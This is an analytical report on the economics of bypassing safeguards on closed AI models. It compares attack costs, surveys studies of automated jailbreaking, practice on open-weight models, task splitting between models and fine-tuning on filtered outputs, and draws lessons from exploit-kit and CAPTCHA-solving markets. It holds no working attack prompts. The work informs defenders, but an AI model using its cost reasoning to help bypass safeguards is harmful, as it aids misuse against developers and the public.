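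Developers could drive s to zero by making a model refuse everything, but the model would be useless. The index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December therefore gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

### Prizes and bounties as prices

Developers pay outsiders bounties for reporting bypasses, and these are the closest thing to a legal market price. Some of the bypasses that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Anthropic's bounty programme. A finder interested only in money would sell to a criminal instead only if the criminal offered more than the bounty, plus enough to compensate for the risk of arrest.

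A bounty is a poor guide to D, though. It reflects what the developer will pay to learn of a weakness, and the finder may have spent an afternoon on it or several months. Contest prizes are no better. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million over 19 contests, but that is only about 12 cents for each of the 8.5 million conversations, so the prizes can't have covered most participants' time. People enter for practice, reputation or fun, and a criminal who had to hire them would probably pay more.

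### How good a bypassed model's answers are

If a bypass made a closed model much less capable, an attacker might be better off with an uncensored model. Earlier researchers had found this kind of loss and called it the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it for 28 bypasses on Claude models from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They compared each model's scores with and without a bypass on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, which the models would normally answer.

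Bypasses lowered Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 33.1%. They lowered Opus 4.6's score by 7.7% when the researchers let it reason for as long as possible. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. With an average bypass, Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than the earlier Sonnet 4.5 did with no bypass. The UK AI Security Institute had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when its own universal bypasses got answers about as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

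If an attacker can recognise a wrong answer and try again with the same chance of success, losing 7.7% of correct answers raises the cost of each correct one by about 8%, and losing 33.1% raises it by about 49%. An unskilled attacker often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and in that case extra attempts don't remove the added risk of failure.

These averages may understate the loss on the work that matters most to an attacker. The loss was greater on questions that need long reasoning. Across all models, it was 21.8% on the hardest set and 12.0% on the set that relied most on memory. In a preliminary test on a task that required many steps of action, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals lost 40% on average. Hacking is much closer to that kind of task than to a multiple-choice exam. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question,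 and a typical user wouldn't try all ten.

Getting past the filter and keeping the model's ability are separate problems. Most of the 28 bypasses rarely got past Anthropic's latest filter. Some of the more elaborate ones succeeded at least half the time but reduced the model's ability by around a third. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking did well on both counts with all three protected models. A seller with an ordinary bypass may therefore have a product that stops working or gives noticeably worse answers.

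### Reuse against discovery

The formula shows how much these numbers matter to one another. Take two bypasses, one that cost $278 to find, FAR.AI's average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one that cost an assumed $4,000, which would pay for 20 hours of an expert's time at the same assumed $200 an hour. Suppose that a $20 account lasts ten tasks, so that a is $2, and that an attempt costs 15 cents. Both of those are assumptions too. For s, use 75%, the lowest success rate that FAR.AI accepts as universal, which makes r/s 20 cents. The cost per task is then:

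| Cost of finding the bypass | Used for 10 tasks | Used for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $278 | $30.00 | $2.48 |
| $4,000 (assumed) | $402.20 | $6.20 |

The expensive bypass, used 1,000 times, costs about a fifth as much per task as the cheap one used ten times. It becomes the cheaper of the two after 144 tasks. A fraudster with only ten tasks wouldn't reach that point alone, but 100 of them sharing a bypass would use it 1,000 times. A seller can therefore afford to find a bypass that no single customer could. Heavy use also makes the developer more likely to notice the bypass, so 1,000 tasks may be optimistic.

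Defenders can raise the cost without making bypasses harder to find. If the developer patches the bypass after 100 tasks instead of 1,000, the cost per task rises from $6.20 to $42.20 for the $4,000 bypass, but only from $2.48 to $4.98 for the $278 one. If the developer instead leaves the bypass in place and bans every account after a single task, a rises to $20 and the costs per task become $24.20 and $20.48, respectively. Fast patching is more effective than fast bans against bypasses that are expensive to find, but bans are more effective against cheap ones, because the attacker can easily replace a lost bypass but still needs an account for every task.

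An uncensored model could help an attacker find a bypass, but the saving per task shrinks as the attacker reuses the bypass. If the model halved the cost of finding the $4,000 bypass, the attacker would save $200 per task over ten tasks but only $2 per task over 1,000. Halving the cost of the $278 bypass would save 14 cents per task over 1,000 tasks.

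## Four ways an uncensored model can affect a bypass

The argument's second premise is that uncensored models lower the cost of bypassing closed models' safeguards. An attacker can use an uncensored model in four ways, each with a different effect on the cost of a completed task. That cost is D/u + a + r/s, where D is the cost of finding a bypass, u is the number of tasks the bypass is used for, a is the cost of lost accounts per task, r is the cost of an attempt, and s is the chance that an attempt works.

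| Role | What the attacker does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Uses the uncensored model instead of the closed one | Fewer people need a bypass, so u may fall |
| Automated attacker | Has the uncensored model search for a bypass | D falls, and s may rise |
| Practice target | Develops attacks on a downloaded model, then tries them on the closed one | D and a fall, if the attacks still work |
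| Partner | Gives the closed model the harmless-looking parts of a task and the uncensored model the rest | D almost disappears, but each task takes more requests |

An uncensored model can make a bypass easier only by serving as an automated attacker or a practice target. Someone who has a good substitute or partner model doesn't need a bypass, so closed safeguards also protect less in those cases, even if bypassing them stays hard.

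### The substitute

Much of the help that researchers try to get from closed models is available without a bypass. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Nobody had deliberately removed the model's refusals, but getting past them took very little effort.

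To find questions for which a closed model would make a difference, the team generated 4,800 candidates about biology. They kept those that strong models could answer, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and that weaker open-weight models usually got wrong, which left only 50. A bypass can therefore do very well on a standard test and still give an attacker little that a free model would not. The 50 questions don't show how often criminals need a closed model, because candidates could also fail for reasons unrelated to open-weight models.

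There is little evidence about which models criminals choose. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that only highly capable attackers are likely to get the most out of frontier AI in the near term, while a broader group adapts commercial and open-source models. It also cites OpenAI's observation that malicious users often use AI to do familiar tasks faster. A free model could probably do many of those tasks well enough, but neither source shows how often attackers have switched from a closed model to an uncensored one.

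Other closed models are also substitutes. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can switch to a model with weaker ones. An attacker can therefore weigh an uncensored model against the most weakly protected closed model as well as against Claude.

If customers switch to free models, a bypass could become more expensive for those who still need it. A bypass that costs $4,000 to find and serves 1,000 tasks costs $4 per task. If uncensored models handle half of those tasks, the cost rises to $8 for each of the rest. The remaining customers may be willing to pay that, since a free model can't do their tasks. A closed model is also still useful to them after a bypass, because the strongest models lose little of their ability. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that a bypass will weaken a model when they argue that it is safe to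 release.

### The automated attacker

A person looking for a bypass tries something, reads the reply and adjusts. A language model can do this instead, which saves the finder's time. An uncensored model won't refuse the work, and no provider can ban it. The closed model's provider can still close the account used to reach that model, so automation lowers D but not necessarily a.

The main study of how well this works is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), whose revised version covers more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used four published attack methods and 50 harmful requests. An attacker got up to 25 tries at each request, and the attack counted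 as successful if any try worked.

More capable models were better attackers, and success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a curve for each target. The median curve is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points make a large difference. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. For that attacker, the curve gives these success rates:

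| Target's exam score | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51% |
| 62% (equal to the attacker) | 31% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 85% | 5% |

When the target was furthest ahead, success never exceeded 20% for any pair.

An attacking model's success correlated most strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, and less with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that success depends on persuasion, but they have only the correlation as evidence. If they are right, a model's coding ability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is as an attacker.

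The curve does not fit every target. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because their developer had trained them heavily to refuse. Without those four, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were. In the public contest that the UK AI Security Institute analysed, it accounted for only about 10%. The contest's attackers were people, who can invent new approaches, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers used four fixed methods. Developers also differ in how much they spend on safeguards, which exam scores do not measure.

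All the attackers in the study are old models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the newest targets date from 2025. The researchers also warn that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than expected from its exam score.

Some results support that warning. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained for this task that succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57.8% against DeepSeek V3.1, neither of which was used in its training. But it failed badly against more cautious model families, so the result is at most a partial exception to the curve.

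OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 against a range of other models, using about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the equivalent stage of training a commercial model. When it had one try and could not consult the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers without this training and far better with it. OpenAI then used the trained attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against that model in a similar test.

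These tests mostly involved prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The success rates don't apply to people seeking forbidden help. But the experiment shows that developers can also use automated attackers, and can start from better models than anyone can download. OpenAI did some of the work with an internal model that does not refuse. The developer may therefore have already trained the target against a stronger attacker than a freely available model.

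Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which defeated Anthropic's filter in Zhu and colleagues' tests, is also automated. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search algorithm, so its success isn't evidence that having an uncensored chatbot helps.

### Whether the attacker has to be uncensored

Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from every attacker model so that refusals would not distort their results. The study therefore can't show how much the removal helped. Measuring that would require testing the same models with their refusals intact.

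Ordinary models can jailbreak other models, at least against some targets. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, instructed four of them to attack nine other models with 70 harmful requests. For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating. This figure pools all the attackers and targets, so it is much higher than most attackers would achieve against any one model. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers together succeeded on only two requests.

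The attackers' behaviour gives some idea of what an uncensored model would add. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful of the four, succeeding on 90% of the requests, but it sometimes recognised that it had obtained something harmful and refused to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13% of the requests. It sometimes misunderstood its task and tried to prevent the attack, and it tended to reveal its plans to the target. Only Grok 3 Mini regularly pressed for more detail after its first success.

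Removing refusals would probably stop an attacking model from withdrawing, but it would not necessarily stop the model from revealing its plans. The benefit is therefore likely to be greatest in long tasks, where the model has to keep going after the first harmful answer. Two of the four attacking models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, are open-weight models that anyone can run privately, so ordinary open-weight models also let an attacker avoid bans. The fair comparison is with an attacker who already has those ordinary models. Uncensored models add only extra persistence, and none of these studies measures how much that lowers D.

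### The practice target

An attacker who practises on a downloaded model can fail as often as necessary without paying or alerting the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about this use.

An uncensored model is a poor practice target because it has no trained refusals to overcome. The attacker needs an open-weight model that still refuses, or a published filter, so deleting every uncensored model would not affect this kind of practice. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working on an open-weight filter model found attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

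An attack that works on a practice model helps only if it also works on the closed model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that this transfer depends on how strongly the attack works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also increased transfer by training the practice model on the target's answers to harmless questions. An attacker may therefore be able to make a better practice model than any available for download.

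*SoK* (2026) compares 13 attack methods and reports average transfer rates from 4% to 43%, but all the targets were fairly small open-weight models. Results from such targets can be misleading. The method with the highest average succeeded at most 5% of the time when the researchers used it directly against four newer closed models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini.

Three of the methods succeeded more often on the second model than on the model the researchers had developed them for, probably because an attack built against a strong, cautious model works easily on a weaker one. This is bad for developers with weak safeguards, but it doesn't help somebody who practises on a free model and then attacks Claude, because they are moving from a weaker model to a stronger one.

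Results from 2026 suggest that a single attack seldom works on many models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents, and counted an attack as successful if the agent made a forbidden payment. Only 83 of the attacks worked on any model, and none worked on more than five. However, payment rules differ from safeguards against misuse, and the attacks transferred much more readily when the model only had to request the payment.

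Few public tests cover several layers of safeguards at once. *STACK* (2025) developed attacks on a stand-in layered defence, and they succeeded 33% of the time against a different layered defence. Both defences were research systems built from open-weight models, without the account monitoring and bans of a commercial service.

The tests by Timm and colleagues come closer to real conditions. No bypass that was universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had mostly rewritten known ideas instead of copying the exact wording, because developers patch widely shared prompts. They think the underlying idea is what transfers. Practice on free models may therefore produce ideas that work on weakly protected services, but there is little evidence that finished attacks get through services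 with the best layered safeguards.

### The partner

Some harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that doesn't. An attacker can use a closed model for the difficult part and an uncensored model for the easy one. This is not a bypass by the definition used here, because the closed model gives no answer that its safeguards are meant to block.

The idea comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). In one test, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B usually lacked the ability. Neither completed more than about 3% of the tasks alone, but together they completed 43%. Mistral 7B had a smaller relative gain, from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, so these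 figures are less certain than if security experts had checked the code.

Combinations generally did better when either model was stronger. Llama 2 7B reached only 10% with the same help from Claude 3 Opus, presumably because it was too weak to use that help well. All the weaker models were ordinary releases. Removing refusals would matter more for parts of a task that an ordinary open-weight model declines.

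Brown and colleagues used their 50 biology questions to compare this approach with four ways of bypassing a closed model. Splitting the task gave more correct answers than any of the bypasses on GPT-4o and o3. It was within two percentage points of the best bypass on two Claude models, and further behind on o3-mini and o1-preview. The approach was about as good as a bypass without requiring one, although answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a project. In the formula, the attacker avoids most of D and pays for several requests instead of one.

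In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) reported a more lasting way to combine a closed model with an uncensored one. They trained uncensored models on answers that a closed model was willing to give, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The best result closed 39% of the gap in scores between the original uncensored model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its safeguards. If those two had scored 20 and 70, for example, the trained model would have scored about 40.

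Answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, raised this to 71% of the same gap. That gap was still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the trained model had not come that close to Claude 4 Opus. Better closed models can still improve uncensored ones through answers that no safeguard blocks. After training, the attacker no longer needs an account, and no later patch or ban can undo the gain.

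Safeguards reduced the effect. In a direct comparison, harmless answers closed 34% of the gap, compared with 51% for harmful ones. Answers on more distant subjects helped much less, so a developer might need to restrict only a narrow field, though this would still burden legitimate users. One strict filter refused more than 99.9% of the researchers' original harmless questions, but they got a similar gain from other questions it allowed.

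An AI grader scored the answers, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. The grader agreed with human experts' preferences 88% of the time, but when the researchers inserted mistakes into good answers, it marked down only about half of the altered answers. One mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so the scores may overstate how useful the trained models are.

A filter that looks at one message at a time is unlikely to detect a partner, because each message is harmless. Brown and colleagues propose judging a user's whole history instead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that this can work. Ten of the 14 methods could keep false alarms within a set limit, and those ten caught 78% to 96% of harmful tasks that the researchers had split into smaller requests. Mixing in harmless requests lowered detection by at most five percentage points.

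An attacker could respond by dividing the requests among several accounts, which would hide the pattern unless the provider could link them. But the attacker would then have to obtain more accounts, so monitoring can raise a by much of what the partner saves on D.

### How the capability gap changes the incentive

A wider capability gap between closed and uncensored models gives attackers more reason to target a closed model, but makes an uncensored model less useful for the attack. The following is a thought experiment about how these two effects combine, and it is not based on measurements.

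Suppose there are 100 harmful tasks and a closed model that could do 85 of them without its safeguards. An attacker uses an uncensored model for every task it can do, then has it search for a bypass for the tasks only the closed model can do. Suppose also that each model's score on the exam equals the share of tasks it can do, and that Panfilov and colleagues' median curve gives the chance of success.

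| Capability gap | Tasks the uncensored model can do | Tasks only the closed model can do | Chance of a bypass | Expected extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 45 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Small | 75 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| None | 85 | 0 | 31% | 0 |

When the closed model is much more capable than the uncensored one, people have good reason to attack it, but the uncensored model is too weak to help much. Skilled people would still find bypasses, with little use of uncensored models. When the two models are equally capable, the uncensored model is most useful for an attack, but a bypass gains the attacker nothing. Under these assumptions, the effect of uncensored models peaks between these extremes, when the uncensored model can do about 72 of the 100 tasks.

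The exact position of the peak means little, because an exam score is a crude measure of the ability to do harm. The general pattern, that a small gap produces the largest expected gain, is more robust. It would hold even if better safeguards made every bypass ten times less likely to succeed, because all the expected gains would shrink by the same factor. The pattern could fail if special training made weak attackers almost as good as strong ones. A large gap would then be the most dangerous, because it leaves the most tasks that only a closed model can do.

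A partnership probably follows a similar pattern, because a very weak uncensored model can't use the closed model's help, as Llama 2 7B's results suggest, and an equally capable one doesn't need it. Substitution instead grows steadily as the capability gap closes.

The gap today is fairly small, about four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking. If the reasoning is right, uncensored models are now nearly as useful for finding bypasses as they will ever be, and the tasks most at risk are those just beyond what the best of them can do. The gap widens when a developer releases a better closed model and narrows as open-weight models catch up, so attackers using free models may be able to break a closed model a few months after its release even if they couldn't at first. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing models whenever a much stronger open-weight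 model appears.

The thought experiment treats each task as a separate search, which suits an attacker working alone. A seller who reuses one bypass many times gains little from an easier search, so the main benefit may be being able to replace the bypass quickly after the developer patches it.

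## What a commodity service is, tested on exploit kits and CAPTCHA solving

The argument's third premise is that sellers can package bypasses for buyers who could not find one themselves. Criminals have sold packaged attacks since at least 2006, and researchers have studied two of these trades closely. One sold exploit kits, which broke into the browsers of people visiting a web page. The other sells solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

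### Five tests

In economics, a commodity is a product that one seller can supply as well as another. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to cybercrime. They argue that when part of a crime becomes a commodity, a criminal can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy".

Bypasses need a stricter definition, because the developer can change the safeguard after the sale. A commodity service passes five tests:

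1. **Standard product.** Every customer gets the same thing, and a rival's version would do about as well.
2. **Low quoted price.** The seller names a price in advance, and it is small compared with what the buyer expects to gain.
3. **No skill needed.** The buyer doesn't have to know how the product works.
4. **Lasting, checkable quality.** The product keeps working after defenders respond, and the buyer can tell a good one from a bad one.
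5. **Expandable supply.** Sellers can meet new demand with more servers or ordinary workers, without finding more experts.

Most uncensored models, like bypasses posted on forums, are free goods rather than commodity services because nobody charges for them. Free goods can spread faster than paid ones, but when the developer patches a free bypass, there is no seller who would lose customers by not replacing it.

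A custom job has a price but isn't a standard product. On the criminal markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, 6,310 of 44,060 listings were for a single named buyer or request, such as a modified keylogger (a program that records what someone types). Hiring an expert to get one answer out of Claude would also be a custom job.

A fraudulent seller takes the money and delivers nothing, or something worthless. The advertisement can look exactly like one for a real service, so the best evidence of genuine trade comes from researchers who bought the product or measured its use.

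### Exploit kits

An exploit is a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. At first, according to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, the same people wrote the exploits and the malware that the exploits installed. Later the work split between specialised groups. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, describe the result, which had three main roles:

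- The kit's author wrote software that checked a visitor's browser and its add-ons, such as Flash and Java, and chose an exploit to match.
- The traffic seller sent people to the kit, often from ordinary websites that someone had hacked.
- The buyer supplied the malware, for example a program that steals banking passwords. The kit installed it on every computer it broke into.

Some services handled both the traffic and the break-in and sold finished infections, so the buyer only had to supply the malware.

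Exploit kit authors at first sold licences. The Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009, and later versions started at $2,200. Blackhole was the most popular kit, and its author instead rented out servers with the kit already installed, at prices from $50 an hour to $500 a month. The rent covered hosting, web addresses, new exploits and customer support.

These prices were low compared with the likely gain. Suppose a renter paid $500 for a month and sent 100,000 visitors to the kit. Traffic services paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits, so the visitors would cost $300 at the top rate. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it breaking into 9% to 14% of visitors' computers. At 9%, the renter would have 9,000 infected computers for $800, or about nine cents each.

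*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) estimates from one measured spam campaign that an infected computer brought in about 50 cents a year, far less than the often-quoted dollar a day. Nine cents is a good price for an infected computer even on the lower estimate. The true cost was probably higher, since traffic services would have charged more than they paid, and the screenshots may come from unusually successful renters.

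People who rented exploit kits didn't need to understand browser exploits, but they did need malware and some way to make money from it. Team Cymru (2011), a security research group that installed and configured more than 40 kits, says success required, among other things, a range of technical skill. The kits therefore removed the need for one difficult skill but didn't make the whole crime easy.

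Exploit kits stayed effective because their developers kept repairing them. The web addresses that hosted kits stayed up for a median of only 2.5 hours, while the hacked sites that sent visitors to them lasted a median of 44 days. When one address went down, a hacked site could send its visitors to another, and 43% of these sites led to more than one kit address over the study period. Customers paid for a steady supply of working addresses and exploits, so no single one had to last. Sellers of bypasses could work the same way if they could find replacements cheaply enough.

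The renter could check the quality by watching the control panel, which showed how many computers the kit had broken into.

Kit authors also needed fewer experts because they rarely had to discover an attack themselves. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports an analysis of 18 exploits used by the top 20 kits. The crucial code in every one came from a security researcher's release, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage campaign. Bypass sellers could copy attacks too, since most of the 67 techniques that FAR.AI combined in its tests came from public papers, code and forums. But copying only helps while the copied attack still works. Kits could use known flaws for as long as people failed to update their browsers, whereas an AI developer can patch a bypass for every user at once.

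Very few developers supplied the exploit kit trade. Grier and colleagues examined about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service in the spring of 2012. They traced 47% of the websites where an attack began to an exploit kit. Blackhole accounted for 28% and the next kit, Incognito, for 10%. In their summary, they attribute 92% of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure includes addresses that led straight to a malware file, where they couldn't tell whether a kit was involved.

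Blackhole also installed the widest range of malware, a sign that many different criminals were renting it. Other kits may have had few customers. For example, 92% of the sites leading to Incognito installed the same password-stealing program, SpyEye. A trade that depends so heavily on one author is fragile. Exploit kits did later decline, but in 2012 Grier and colleagues thought many other kits could replace any that disappeared.

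### CAPTCHA solving

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website shows to people opening an account or posting a comment, in order to prevent misuse. Around 2010 it usually consisted of distorted letters that people could read and most software could not. Sellers offer a way around this safeguard by solving CAPTCHAs at a price per thousand. The news site Krebs on Security (2010) called CAPTCHAs little more than a speed bump for people who create fake accounts in bulk.

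The customer runs a program that opens accounts. When a puzzle appears, the program sends the image to a solving service, which passes it to a worker, often in a low-wage country. The worker types the letters and the program enters them on the website. To test these services, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, sent a puzzle to each of eight of them every five minutes, in most cases for three to four months. They also signed up as workers at two sites that supplied the labour.

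| Service | Price per 1,000 | Wrong answers | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 seconds |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 seconds |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 seconds |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 13.4% | 15.9 seconds |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 10.3% | 17.3 seconds |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 seconds |
| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 11.9% | 21.3 seconds |
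| ImageToText | $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 seconds |

The more expensive services were hardly more accurate. BeatCaptchas and DeCaptcher had nearly identical response times and some of the same error messages, which suggests that BeatCaptchas passed its puzzles to DeCaptcher while charging three times as much. Sellers struggled to keep prices high. One program for opening accounts worked only with a service that charged more than $20 per 1,000 puzzles, until an independent programmer wrote an add-on that let users switch to DeCaptcher. Two of the more expensive services closed during the study, and the researchers suspect that cheaper rivals drove them out.

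The buyer didn't need to know how to read distorted text by computer, and could check the quality at once because the website either accepted or rejected each answer. Customers paid for correct answers that arrived too late, but not for wrong ones. If a service charges $2 per 1,000 answers and 70% of them are both correct and on time, 1,000 useful answers cost $2/0.7, or $2.86. The formula for bypass cost uses the same calculation, r/s.

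Supply grew easily because almost anyone could do the work. Pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Motoyama and colleagues estimated from the speed of Antigate's answers that it had at least 400 to 500 workers available at once. They put the whole industry's capacity at about a million puzzles a day.

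People could also adapt to new puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft started using one that asked visitors to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Within about five weeks, DeCaptcher was selling solutions at double its usual price. It got only 46.5% right, with a median wait of 39 seconds, so changing the puzzle still made the bypass worse for a while.

Human CAPTCHA solvers outcompeted software, even though running a program again costs almost nothing, because websites changed their puzzles as soon as a program could read them. The maker of Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, spent years updating its solver and then added a connection to human solving services. The owner of one service told the researchers that he had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time".

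Motoyama and colleagues show why with an example. Suppose a new solver costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of puzzles. Workers charge $0.50 per 1,000 correct answers, so $10,000 would buy 20 million. The solver would have to make more than 65 million attempts to match that, and the website would probably change its puzzle first. In the notation used for bypasses, D is $10,000 and u has to reach 20 million.

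Sellers of AI bypasses face the same problem with patches, but they can't solve it as cheaply, because no large pool of unskilled workers can get past the filters on a strong closed model. Three quarters of the people who entered Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 never broke one. An uncensored model that searches for bypasses automatically could be the nearest equivalent, but it would have to replace patched bypasses reliably on the newest models, and most of the evidence so far is about older ones.

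### Why a cheap bypass did not make CAPTCHAs useless

Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would not prevent automated sign-ups as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues agree that CAPTCHAs don't stop a determined attacker, but they argue that a CAPTCHA should be judged by how much it reduces the attacker's profit.

The paper's example is email spam. An earlier study found that each message earned about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, solving the CAPTCHA for a new account costs $0.001, so the spammer has to send 100 messages from the account to break even. If the email provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. The provider can save its more expensive checks, such as sending a code to a phone, for accounts that get close to 100 messages. Google did something like this, and Gmail accounts on the criminal market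 went from about $8 per 1,000 to being hard to find at any price.

The cost also reduces the number of attackers. The service owner the researchers interviewed had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of the traffic. Presumably many of the others couldn't make enough money from each account to buy in bulk.

Raising the price of CAPTCHA solving would deter more people, but Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* doubts that governments could do this and notes that it would also affect legitimate outsourcing.

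How well this reasoning applies to closed AI models depends on what the attacker earns from each task. A cost of a tenth of a cent matters to a spammer who earns a thousandth of a cent per message. A bypass that costs $6 per task would ruin a spammer who has the model write every message separately, but it would hardly matter to an extortionist who expects thousands of dollars from a single victim. Safeguards that only add cost therefore protect best against high-volume, low-value misuse and do little against rare, serious attacks, for which an attacker would pay much more.

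Criminals were still using CAPTCHA-solving services more than a decade after the market appeared. In F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*, from around 2021, a former law enforcement officer describes taking a job at one of them.

### Markets full of cheats

Exploit kits and CAPTCHA solving are well known partly because they worked. Herley and Florêncio, then researchers at Microsoft, studied a much less successful trade in open chat channels, where people advertised stolen card numbers, hacked computers and tools for fake bank websites. They argue that most of the people who traded there were losing money to cheats, known as rippers. Other researchers had taken the number of advertisements as a sign of a rich and mature economy.

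The argument uses George Akerlof's model of a "market for lemons", in which sellers know a product's quality and buyers don't. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above q for a product of quality q, which is worth 1.5q to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every product would sell.

Now suppose buyers can't see the quality, and the going price is p. Only owners whose product has a quality below p will offer it, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers value that at 0.75p and won't pay p. This happens at any price, so nothing sells, even though every owner could have made a deal with an informed buyer.

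Cheats, known as rippers, act as a tax on whatever trade remains. Herley and Florêncio give an example in which a stolen card number is worth $350 to a fraudster, but banks block 90% of the fraud, so a genuine number yields $35 on average. Numbers sell for $3.50, and buyers want to double their money, so they need $7 back for each number they buy. They would get exactly that if one number in five were genuine and the other four came from rippers.

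The 80% depends heavily on how much fraud the banks block. If they blocked 98%, a genuine number would be worth $7 and the same price would imply no cheating. Still, there is direct evidence that cheating was common. In one study that Herley and Florêncio cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes. Other researchers found that tools for making fake bank websites secretly sent the stolen passwords to the tool's author as well as to the buyer.

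Herley and Florêncio also point out that none of the studies they reviewed recorded a completed sale. Symantec, a security company, added up the asking prices of all the card numbers it saw and got $163 million, then estimated their potential value at $5.3 billion. If a quarter of the numbers sold and buyers doubled their money, the value would be only $82 million. Herley and Florêncio argue that criminals who could make real money worked in gangs with partners they already trusted and avoided open channels.

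The evidence for the theory comes from channels where a dishonest seller could change names and start again, but later criminal markets added customer reviews and held the buyer's payment until delivery. The theory also helps explain why CAPTCHA solving worked so well. Buyers could test every answer within seconds and paid nothing for wrong ones, so they had little to fear from dishonest sellers.

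A bypass is harder to judge. Anyone can see whether a closed model has refused, but an unskilled buyer often can't tell whether its answer is right. Attack code is easier to check than a chemical procedure because the buyer can run it. Nobody can predict whether the developer will soon patch the bypass.

How the seller charges can make up for some of this. The seller bears the loss from a patch if customers pay per answered request, but customers bear it if they pay a flat fee for the bypass itself. The seller can also sell the same text to hundreds of people, whose combined use makes an early patch more likely. Herley and Florêncio describe the same problem with lists of email addresses, which lose value each time someone uses them.

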